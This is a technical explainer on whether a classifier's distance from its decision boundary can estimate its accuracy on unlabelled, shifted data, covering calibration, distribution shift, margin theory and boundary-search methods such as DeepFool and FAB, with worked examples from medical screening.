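# Distance to the Decision Boundary as a Proxy for Neural Network Accuracy

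## Classifiers, decision boundaries and accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that it puts in the right class. Measuring accuracy requires labels, the right class for each input, which people are usually paid to assign by hand. Because labels are so expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy on new data without them. One proposal uses each new input's distance from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's predicted class changes.

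The need is clear in breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won EU clearance for a system that reports on clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening examinations are normal, and at least one radiologist still reads any that the system does not find clearly normal (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). Suppose a hospital runs such a system for a few years. New images arrive every day, and nobody records a second opinion on the ones the system clears.

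Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss the same arrangement for chest X-rays in the United Kingdom, where the law still requires a person to sign the report. They warn that once radiologists leave the process, the hospital also loses its discrepancy audits, the usual check on reporting quality. Meanwhile, the system's accuracy can fall as the patients change, the hospital buys new scanners or doctors revise the diagnostic criteria. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. That would work, but radiologists would have to label images again, which is laborious according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*.

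The hospital has two sets of data. The source data are the labelled test images used to measure the system's accuracy before it went into use. The target data are the new, unlabelled images on which the hospital wants to know the system's accuracy.

### From scores to a boundary

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and computes one number for each class. These raw class scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A further step, the softmax function, turns the logits z_1, …, z_k into positive numbers that add up to one:

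p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

The largest of these numbers is the top softmax probability, which people often use as the network's confidence. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes the prediction. Using softmax doesn't ensure anything about how often the prediction is right.

The geometry is easiest to see with two classes and inputs that consist of only two measurements, x1 and x2. Each input is then a point in the plane. Suppose that the logit for "abnormal" exceeds the logit for "normal" by

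3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10.

The classifier predicts "abnormal" where this difference is positive and "normal" where it is negative. The decision boundary is the line where the difference equals zero. At the point (2, 1.5), the difference is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, so the classifier predicts "abnormal". The logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits, is 2, and the top softmax probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The input distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. Here it is the shortest distance from the point to the line, which is 2/5 = 0.4 because the vector (3, 4) has length 5.

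The definitions stay the same with more classes and more measurements. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. They define the distance from an input x to the boundary as the length of the shortest vector δ such that x + δ lies on it. This length depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change, which could be the ordinary straight-line length or the largest change to any single pixel. The distance is harder to compute in higher dimensions. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and a deep network's boundary in that space bends. Finding the exact distance is generally intractable, so researchers use estimates.

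A point's distance to the decision boundary depends only on the trained network, so finding it doesn't require the point's true label. People assign the true labels, and an error is a point whose label differs from the class on its side of the boundary. Anyone with access to the network can therefore estimate the distance for a new image, but nobody can tell from the network alone whether its prediction for that image is correct.

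### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a classifier is about equally accurate on any two sets of inputs that lie at similar distances from its decision boundary.

In *Aries*, a 2023 paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering, Hu, Guo and colleagues used this idea to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. They illustrate it with a two-class plane like the one above, cut into three bands by distance from the boundary. They assume that all points within a band have a similar chance of being predicted correctly. They measure each band's accuracy on labelled data, and then need only count how many of the new points fall into each band. Mickisch and colleagues mention earlier work by Jiang and others, who estimated the distance to the boundary on training images and used it to build a measure related to the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on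 its training data and on fresh data.

The hypothesis has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, two random halves of a single test set have the same accuracy in each band, apart from sampling noise. This agreement comes from random sampling, so it would hold just as well if the bands were based on any other property of the images, such as average brightness. The hospital needs the strong reading, on which a band keeps its accuracy when the new images come from other patients and another scanner. We call this requirement, that accuracy within each group be the same on source and target data, the invariance condition.

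### Three tasks that look alike

People want several different things from a label-free score, and a score can deliver one of them without the others.

A hospital may want to know which individual predictions to distrust. In the usual set-up, which *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes, the system computes a confidence score for each image and sends images that score below some threshold to a human reader. Only the order of the scores matters, since a different scale just moves the threshold. A common measure of the order is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct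 and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average.

The hospital may instead want a single percentage that estimates the classifier's accuracy on the whole month's images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes this task as starting with a trained model, a labelled source data set and an unlabelled target data set with the same classes. Hu and colleagues built Aries for this task. Ranking the images is of little help here because the estimate depends on the size of the scores, so calibration matters. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, seven in ten of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.7 are correct. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so on data where calibration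 holds, average confidence gives the estimate. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

Bernhardt and colleagues show that a model's confidence can rank its predictions well without matching its accuracy. They simulate two models that make identical predictions. For each input, the chance of a correct prediction is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so both models are right about half the time. The first model reports exactly that chance as its confidence. The second reports 0.9 plus a tenth of it, so its confidence never drops below 0.9 and averages about 0.95. Both models rank their predictions in the same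 order and have an AUROC of 0.82, but their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45. A hospital could use either model to pick out doubtful images, but anyone who took the second model's average confidence as its accuracy would overestimate that accuracy by about 45 percentage points.

Conversely, a classifier's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its errors. For example, a classifier that assigns 0.9 confidence to every image and is right on 90% of them gives the correct overall accuracy, but its scores are the same for correct and wrong predictions. According to *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), some methods that reduce overconfidence during training also make correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart, because they lower confidence in all predictions and so blur the differences between easy and hard inputs.

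Another task is choosing the best of several ready-made models for a new setting without labelling any data there, as in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021). Two of the Aries researchers treat this as a separate problem in *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). An estimator that puts every model's accuracy ten points too high gives poor accuracy estimates but still ranks the models perfectly. If its errors are only one point in either direction, the estimates are good, but it may rank two models in the wrong order when their accuracies differ by half a point.

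In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the same scores on both problems, tracking one fixed network across test sets and ranking many networks on one test set, and found that a score can work well on one and poorly on the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, average top softmax probability closely followed a fixed network's accuracy as the images got worse, but it was almost no help in ranking 65 networks on one noisy version of the same images. For the fixed network, they checked whether a score rises and falls with accuracy across many test sets. This is less than the hospital needs, because converting such a score into a percentage still requires labelled data sets.

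### How data change

Distribution shift means any difference between the distributions of the source and target data. For an input x with true class y, the joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y | x) = p(y)·p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions, each of which holds one factor fixed and lets the other change.

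Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Under label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), does not. For example, a clinic sees many more flu cases in January than in July, but patients with flu have much the same symptoms in both months.

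The labelling rule can change too. If a town lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30, a car travelling at 40 is now speeding, even if traffic moves as it did before. Here p(x) stays constant and p(y | x) changes. Researchers call this concept shift. Revised diagnostic criteria have the same effect in a hospital.

A further case is new subgroups, where a class keeps its name but gains members of a kind missing from the source data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. This is often a form of covariate shift, since a drawn dog still counts as a dog. It deserves its own name because the source data contain no labelled drawings, and so no direct evidence of how accurately the classifier labels them, whatever their distance from the boundary.

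The hospital will seldom know which type of shift it faces. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, and the speed limit example shows why. A roadside camera records the same traffic before and after the limit is lowered, so a classifier that learned the old limit produces the same distances and softmax probabilities, and any estimate computed from them is also unchanged. The classifier's accuracy still falls, because it continues to label a car travelling at 40 as "not speeding" when that car is now over the limit.

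A detectable change in the data, however, does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers, but only in directions that do not affect the final layer's output. A monitor on the representations detected the change in all six trials, yet the outputs, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same to within rounding error. An alarm for distribution shift therefore cannot replace an estimate of accuracy.

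### The image collections

Hu and colleagues tested Aries on two public collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplanes and birds, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For new data they used corrupted versions of both, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced these in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. A bird in artificial fog is still labelled "bird", so researchers can hide the labels, estimate the accuracy and then compare the estimate with the true accuracy. However, the mix of classes and the labelling rule never change, so these collections only test a short list of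 computer-generated effects.

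## Why accuracy might depend on distance from the boundary

The hypothesis contains three claims. The simplest is that the classifier is right more often on images far from its boundary than on images close to it. If this is true, the hospital can use distance to pick out doubtful images for a radiologist. The other two claims are the weak and strong readings of the hypothesis. The weak reading, which covers random samples from one distribution, is enough to estimate accuracy on more images of the kind the hospital has already labelled. Estimating accuracy on shifted data requires the strong reading, the invariance condition.

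### Random samples agree on almost anything

The weak reading holds apart from sampling noise, and Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a bound on that noise. Divide the possible inputs into any B regions, draw labelled inputs at random, and measure the classifier's accuracy in each region. Let N be the number of labelled inputs in a region and V the measured accuracy times one minus the measured accuracy. With probability at least 1 − α, the measured and true accuracies differ in every region by at most

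√(2·V·ln(3B/α)/N) + 3·ln(3B/α)/N.

With ten regions, α = 0.1 and a measured accuracy of 90%, the bound is 4.9 percentage points for a region with 1,000 labelled inputs and 1.2 for one with 10,000. Distance does not appear in the formula. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove a similar guarantee for the case where the same labelled data also determine where the regions begin and end. They assume only that the labelled and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

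Hu and colleagues first tested their hypothesis in this easy setting. They ran each network 50 times on every image with randomly chosen units switched off, and used the share of runs that gave the most frequent label as a proxy for distance. They then split the test images randomly into two parts and grouped the images in each part into buckets with similar shares. Accuracy in each bucket was similar across the two parts, and the bucket accuracies from one part predicted the overall accuracy of the other to within 0.05 to 0.43 percentage points. They took this as support for the hypothesis, but the bound above predicts much the same result for any buckets. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy rises with distance, because buckets with more agreement between runs were also more accurate, which random splitting does not guarantee.

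For shifted data, the bucket estimate takes each bucket's accuracy on the source data and weights it by the bucket's share of the target data. Its error is therefore

sum over buckets of (target share) × (source accuracy − target accuracy).

Under the invariance condition every term is zero, but the sum can also be close to zero when large terms cancel. One of Hu and colleagues' networks was right on 99.57% of the original CIFAR-10 test images on which all 50 runs agreed, but on only 95.10% of such images in the brightened set. Most images fall in this bucket, but the bucket estimate for the brightened set was off by only 0.01 points. If these figures are right, the network must have become more accurate on the less certain images, by just enough to offset this drop. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence for the invariance condition.

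### Why accuracy should rise with distance

Suppose there are two classes, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to the first. An optimal classifier predicts the more likely class for every input. Its boundary is the set where η(x) = 1/2, and its probability of being correct at x is 1/2 + |2η(x) − 1|/2. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) explains that classification is hard close to this boundary because either label is plausible there.

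That alone does not make distant inputs easy, since η could stay near 1/2 over a wide region. Theorists rule this out by assumption. Blaschzyk and Steinwart (2016), in *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions*, consider distributions for which some constants c and γ satisfy

d(x)^γ ≤ c·|2η(x) − 1|,

where d(x) is the distance from x to the best boundary. It follows that the best classifier's accuracy at x is at least 1/2 + d(x)^γ/(2c). This minimum rises with distance, but inputs near the boundary may still be easy, so two data sets that both satisfy the condition can have quite different accuracies at the same distance. A condition in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) adds a maximum that also depends on distance. The closer the minimum and maximum are, the less the accuracy at a given distance can vary, and if they coincide,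 distance determines accuracy completely.

### A case where distance is enough

They do coincide in a standard textbook example. Two classes are equally common. The inputs of one follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on a point m, those of the other a Gaussian centred on −m, and both have variance s² in every direction. At an input x, the densities of the two classes are proportional to exp(−|x − m|²/(2s²)) and exp(−|x + m|²/(2s²)). When we divide the first by the second, the squared lengths of x and m cancel, and the odds in favour of the class at m are

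exp(2·m·x/s²),

where m·x is the dot product of the two vectors. The best classifier predicts that class when m·x is positive. Its boundary is the flat surface m·x = 0, halfway between the two centres, and x lies at distance d = |m·x|/|m| from it. Turning the odds into a probability gives

accuracy at distance d = 1/(1 + exp(−2|m|d/s²)).

With |m| = s = 1, the classifier is right on 73% of inputs at distance 0.5, 88% at distance 1 and 98% at distance 2.

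Accuracy here depends on x only through its distance from the boundary. Two inputs at distance 1 may be far apart, or on opposite sides of the boundary, but the classifier has an 88% chance of being right on each. So if the new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, and p(y | x) stays the same, accuracy at each distance also stays the same. Overall accuracy on the source data is 84.1%. If half of the target inputs lie at distance 0.5 and half at distance 1, the true accuracy on the target data is the average of 73.1% and 88.1%, which is 80.6%. The bucket estimate gives exactly this figure without any target labels. In practice, a bucket covers a range of distances. One that runs from 0.5 to 1 holds inputs with accuracies from 73% to 88%, so its average accuracy can change if the target inputs are distributed differently within that range.

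*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that, under covariate shift, the frequency of a class among inputs with a given confidence score stays the same if and only if the average true probability of that class over those inputs stays the same. The argument only needs the score to be a function of the input, so it also applies to distance. The invariance condition therefore does not require every input at a given distance to be equally hard.

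In their example, the input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the target data. The classifier gives the first class a score of 1 − x²/4, while its true probability is 1 − |x|/2. A score of 0.75 can come from x = −1, which is more common in the source data, or from x = 1, which is more common in the target data. The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so the frequency of the first class at this score is 0.5 on both data sets, and the score is too high by the same amount on each. If the true probability were instead 0.2 at −1 and 0.8 at 1, the frequency at a score of 0.75 would be 36% on the source data and 64% on the target data.

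### What real networks lack

A trained network's boundary is not the best one. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with |m| = s = 1, if the learned boundary is at 0.5 instead of 0, the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 are both at distance 1 from it, but the network is right 95.3% of the time at 1.5 and only 73.1% at −0.5. The bucket estimate, which averages the two over the source data, is 82.7%. This is about 13 points too low if all the target inputs at this distance are at 1.5, and about 10 points too high if they are all at −0.5. Separate buckets for each predicted class would fix this example, but not a boundary that is tilted in two or more dimensions, because then the accuracy at a given distance also varies along the boundary.

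*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a network's logits as the true logits plus an error. It points out that logit-based methods assume this error is reasonably small and does not badly disturb the ranking of the classes.

Accuracy may also depend on something that distance doesn't capture. Suppose that, at some distance, a network is right on 95% of images from an old scanner and 75% of images from a new one. If 90% of the source images at this distance come from the old scanner, the source accuracy is 93%. If the target images come equally from both, the true accuracy is 85%, and the bucket estimate is eight points too high. The estimate is wrong because the mix of scanners changed, even though the correct label for each image stayed the same.

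*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) addresses the general problem of estimating accuracy from groups. People who know the data define the groups, for example by whether a product review contains the word "not", and the method reweights the groups to match the target data. The paper shows that the estimate is biased if the groups leave out a property that both affects correctness and changes between source and target. Reweighting within the bucket as well would correct the scanner estimate. Gupta and colleagues do this under covariate shift by weighting each labelled input by how common such inputs are in the target data relative to the source data. Here the weights are 5/9 for old-scanner images and 5 for new-scanner images, which gives the correct 85%. But the hospital would have to know or estimate those weights, and it can't get them from the distances.

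The problem is worse when p(y | x) changes, as with the lowered speed limit, or when noise in the images makes the classes harder to tell apart at every distance. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study language models that grade answers, and ask whether a map from the grader's score to the chance that an answer is correct still works on a new task. They construct two target data sets with the same distribution of scores. The map fitted to source data is exactly right on one and off by one half on the other. They also prove that some pairs of data sets are impossible to tell apart without labels, and that any procedure limited to labelled source data and unlabelled target data has a calibration error of at least 1/4 on one of the two, because it must give the same answer for both and the right answers differ.

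An estimate therefore has to rest on an assumption about the shift. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use signals such as a classifier's largest logit to predict whether each of its outputs is correct, then average these predictions over the target data. They say that, without assumptions about how the source and target data differ, nobody can ensure that the predictions are calibrated on the target data. One assumption they consider reasonable is that the target data are a subgroup of the source data.

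*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes instead that accuracy changes by the same ratio in every confidence group. If overall accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, a group with 98% accuracy on the source data would fall to 88.2%. This may be more realistic than assuming no change, but it requires an estimate of overall target accuracy, which the hospital doesn't have.

### Boundaries in sparse and dense regions

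Another assumption, called low-density separation, is that the best boundary runs through regions with few inputs. According to *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015), this is equivalent to the cluster assumption, that each dense cluster of inputs belongs to a single class. Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, used it to train classifiers on both labelled and unlabelled inputs, by placing the boundary where inputs are sparse. Feofanov, Tiomoko and Virmaux (2023) explain in *Random Matrix Analysis to Balance between Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* that unlabelled inputs can help only if their distribution contains information about the labels, and that low-density separation is one way to connect the two.

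Xie and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why logits can predict accuracy. Distance from the boundary is informative where the boundary runs through a sparse region, and they cite Mickisch and colleagues' finding that errors tend to lie close to the boundary. Distance has little predictive power if the boundary cuts through a dense region. In an extreme case, the boundary passes through the centre of a round cluster of mammograms that are all normal. The classifier is then right about every image on one side and wrong about every image on the other, so its accuracy is 50% at every distance. The hospital could learn from the distances that many images lie near the boundary, but not that they all belong to one class.

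Distance can be useful even when the boundary runs through a dense region. In the Gaussian example with |m| = s = 1, the two classes overlap so much that the data are densest at the boundary, but the formula for accuracy at each distance is still exact. With |m| = 3, the boundary lies in a gap where the density is about 45 times lower than at the class centres. The share of inputs within 0.5 of the boundary is 24% when |m| = 1 and 0.6% when |m| = 3. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) makes the general point that low-density separation gives no information about how noisy the labels are. Blaschzyk and Steinwart likewise use separate conditions for the noise at a given distance and the share of inputs near the boundary.

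The density of inputs near the boundary matters more when the boundary is in the wrong place. Moving the boundary by 0.1 changes the prediction for 2.4% of inputs in the overlapping case and about 0.05% in the separated case.

Under distribution shift, a gap in the source data may not be a gap in the target data. Xie and colleagues note that low-density separation comes from a setting where labelled and unlabelled inputs share one distribution. Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images, which moves a cluster of normal mammograms onto the boundary. The bucket estimate would give them the accuracy measured on the few source images near the boundary. Those source images were hard because they looked partly normal and partly abnormal, so their accuracy is weak evidence of the accuracy on normal images that are merely too bright.

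## Measuring distance in the input space

To use the hypothesis, the hospital needs each image's input distance, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the image's predicted class. Most methods for estimating this distance come from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. That research often defines the distance using the true class instead of the predicted one. For instance, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) sets the distance to zero for any input that the network already gets wrong. The hospital can't do this because it doesn't know which images the network gets wrong.

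### The choice of norm

Four norms are common. L2 is the straight-line length, L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs, and L0 is the number of values that change.

For a linear classifier with logit difference w·x + b, the L2 distance is |w·x + b|/|w|. In the earlier example, w = (3, 4) and the point (2, 1.5) has a logit difference of 2, so its L2 distance is 0.4. For the L∞ distance, we divide the logit difference by 3 + 4 = 7 instead, which gives 0.29, because both measurements can change by the full amount at once. For L1, we divide by the larger weight, 4, which gives 0.5, because the smallest L1 change that reaches the boundary alters only x2.

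With a single flat boundary, changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the order of the inputs stays the same. A deep network's boundary has many pieces that face different ways, so changing the norm can change the order. Suppose a second input lies near a piece with w = (5, 0) and has a logit difference of 1.75. Its distance to the boundary is 0.35 in both L2 and L∞. The first input's distance is 0.4 in L2 and 0.29 in L∞, so the second input is closer in L2 but further away in L∞.

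The effect grows with the number of pixels. For a 64 by 64 colour image, a flat boundary that depends equally on all 12,288 values is 111 times closer in L∞ than in L2, while one that depends on a single value is equally close in both. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network that resists small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. The same images can therefore fall into different buckets under different norms, and the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one norm.

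### Searching for the boundary

A deep network has no such formula, but close to any given input it is roughly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced a search of the same name that relies on this. With two classes, it computes the logit difference f at the current point and its gradient ∇f, the vector that points in the direction in which f rises fastest. It then treats the network as a linear function with that value and gradient, and steps to the point where the linear function is zero:

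x_new = x − f(x)·∇f(x)/|∇f(x)|².

If the predicted class hasn't changed, the search repeats the calculation from the new point. When the class changes, the estimate is the length of the vector sum of the steps. The steps can converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total by 2%. In the experiments, it usually needed fewer than three steps.

With more classes, the algorithm divides each rival class's logit gap by the length of the corresponding gradient difference at each step, then moves toward the class with the smallest result. Another class can be closer than the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1 and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 1. A third class that trails by 3, with a gradient difference of length 6, has its boundary at distance 0.5.

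Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool's search as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest change. For example, suppose f(x1, x2) = x2 − x1², so the boundary is a parabola, and the search starts at (0, 2). The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool steps straight down to (0, 0), a distance of 2, not counting the extra 2%. But the nearest boundary points, at about (±1.22, 1.5), are only 1.32 away.

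*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, a search that aims to find the smallest change. Whereas DeepFool's steps depend only on the current point, FAB projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search closer to the original. When FAB crosses the true boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and looks for a closer crossing. It ends with a short search along the line between the original and the best point so far. FAB also keeps pixel values in their valid range when it computes a projection, while DeepFool clips them afterwards.

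Finally, FAB can restart from random points near the original. It needs a restart in the parabola example, because its first step from (0, 2) also goes straight down. Suppose it restarts from (1, 2), where the linearised boundary is the line x2 = 2·x1 − 1. Projecting (1, 2) onto this line gives (1.4, 1.8), which is 1.41 from the original input. Projecting the original input onto it gives (1.2, 1.4), which is 1.34 away. Both points are across the parabola, and both distances are much closer to the true distance of 1.32 than DeepFool's estimate is.

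The improvement varies across real networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Croce and Hein report an average L2 distance of 0.28 with DeepFool and 0.21 with FAB. For a handwritten-digit network trained to resist L∞ changes, the averages were 4.95 with DeepFool and 1.12 with FAB.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither the true distance nor FAB's result. But it can stall searches that follow the gradient of the training loss, because that gradient vanishes when the logits are large. On one CIFAR-10 network, a search of this kind that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 left the accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3% with the same limit. Someone relying on the first search would have overestimated the distance to the boundary for almost every image.

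### Upper and lower bounds

If changing an input alters the predicted class, the boundary is no further away than the size of that change. Every successful search therefore gives an upper bound, and the smallest result from several searches is the tightest. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 search methods, allowing each the same number of passes through the network. Only a few did consistently well, and different implementations of the same method sometimes gave significantly different distances. Scionis and colleagues combine several searches with random restarts. Using up to 12,000 passes per image, their combinations scored at least 98% of the best result from their own pool of searches, on networks not used to design the combinations. A smaller change that every search in the pool missed would not affect this score.

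A lower bound requires a proof that no change below a certain size alters the class. One kind of proof bounds how steep the network can be. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that if the logit margin can change by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of change in the input, then an input with margin m lies at least m/L from the boundary. In the parabola example, the gradient's length is at most 2.13 within 0.94 of the starting point. The logit difference starts at 2, so it can't reach zero within that distance. The true distance of 1.32 is therefore between 0.94 and the 1.34 that the search found. For a deep network, a constant that holds for all inputs is often much larger than the slope near a particular image, which makes the lower bound weak.

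Verification programs compute tighter bounds around one image. A method in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a linear function A·x + c that is never larger than the logit gap between the predicted class and a rival anywhere within ε of the image x0. The gap in that region is then at least

A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the straight-line length of A if ε is an L2 distance, and the sum of its absolute entries if ε is an L∞ distance. If this number is positive for every rival class, the boundary is more than ε away. If it isn't, the boundary may still be more than ε away, because the linear function may be too far below the true gap.

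Computing the exact distance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear and the distance is easy to compute. But 50 units allow 2^50 patterns, about 10^15, and real networks have far more units. Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, though not always enough to make the search practical.

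Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed almost exact distances for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used a search to find a change to the image that altered its classification, then used a verifier to test whether a smaller change would also work. They repeated the test until the interval containing the smallest possible change was shorter than 0.001. They did this for ten images, with each of the nine other classes as the target. For L∞ changes to images given to a network with ordinary training, the verifier finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the changes found by the search averaged 0.042, and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038. Across the experiments, however, the smallest possible change was often 30% or 40% smaller than the one found by the search, because the search had started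 in the wrong direction.

Verifiers have improved since then but are still slow. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes one that tests whether changes to a few pixels can alter a prediction. With time limits of 30 to 60 minutes per case, it verified 99.8% of candidate cases for three pixels and 86.6% for five.

The hospital may not need exact distances, because the argument about covariate shift applies to any score that is a function of the image, including a DeepFool estimate that is 40% too high. But the hospital must use the same search with the same settings on both data sets. If it searched more thoroughly on the new images than on the old ones, the search itself would make the new images appear closer to the boundary.

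### A guarantee near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the error of a simpler estimate. Starting from an image, they follow the gradient's direction in a straight line until the class changes, and call the length of this line t. For any ρ greater than √2 and up to 2, there is a radius σ such that, for every image within σ of the boundary, the true L2 distance d satisfies

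t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t.

The parabola shows why the bound holds only near the boundary. From (0, 1), the line straight down has length 1 and the true distance is 0.87, so t is 1.15 times d. The ratio t/d rises to 1.51 from (0, 2) and 2.07 from (0, 4), which is too high even for ρ = 2.

The proof assumes that the network is a smooth function whose gradient is never zero on the boundary. ReLU networks have kinks, so Brau and colleagues treat them as approximations of smooth functions. The radius depends on how small the gradient gets and how sharply the function curves near the boundary. They could not calculate the radius for a real network, so they estimated it by comparing t with distances from slower searches. For ρ = 1.46 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.13, and about 850 of the 5,424 images they tested were that close to the boundary. A few images within this radius still violated the bound. A radius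 estimated from one set of images may also be too large for new ones, so the hospital could not treat the bound as guaranteed.

They also compared t/ρ with CLEVER, a method that estimates a Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points near the image. They allowed each method about 20 evaluations of the network per class, although CLEVER's recommended setting is more than 500,000. For CIFAR-10 images within the estimated radius, CLEVER's supposed lower bound exceeded the measured distance 49% of the time, compared with 0.12% for t/ρ. With so few samples, CLEVER can easily miss the point where the gradient is steepest, which makes its Lipschitz estimate too low and its bound too high.

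### Estimates from predicted labels alone

A vendor might show a hospital only a model's label, "normal" or "abnormal", and not its logits or gradients. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated distance to the decision boundary from labels alone, to guess whether an input was in a network's training data.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use a search called HopSkipJump in one of their methods. It starts from a random input that the network puts in a different class, then moves along the boundary while reducing the distance to the original. It needs many predictions from the network but no other information. The resulting distance is again an upper bound, and they report that it comes close to the results of stronger searches with full access to the network.

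A simpler method is to add random noise to many copies of the image and count how many keep their class. Suppose that the boundary is flat, the image lies at L2 distance d from it, and the noise in each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the class, and this part also has standard deviation s. The expected share of copies that keep their class is therefore

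Φ(d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = 0.4, the share is 84% for an image at distance 0.4 and 97.7% for one at distance 0.8. The hospital could work backwards from the share to the distance. But if it used 1,000 copies, it could hardly distinguish distances above about 3s, because almost every copy would keep its class.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that crude distance estimates from noise identified training data nearly as well as boundary searches did. The two methods may still rank individual images differently.

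### The nearest direction and random directions

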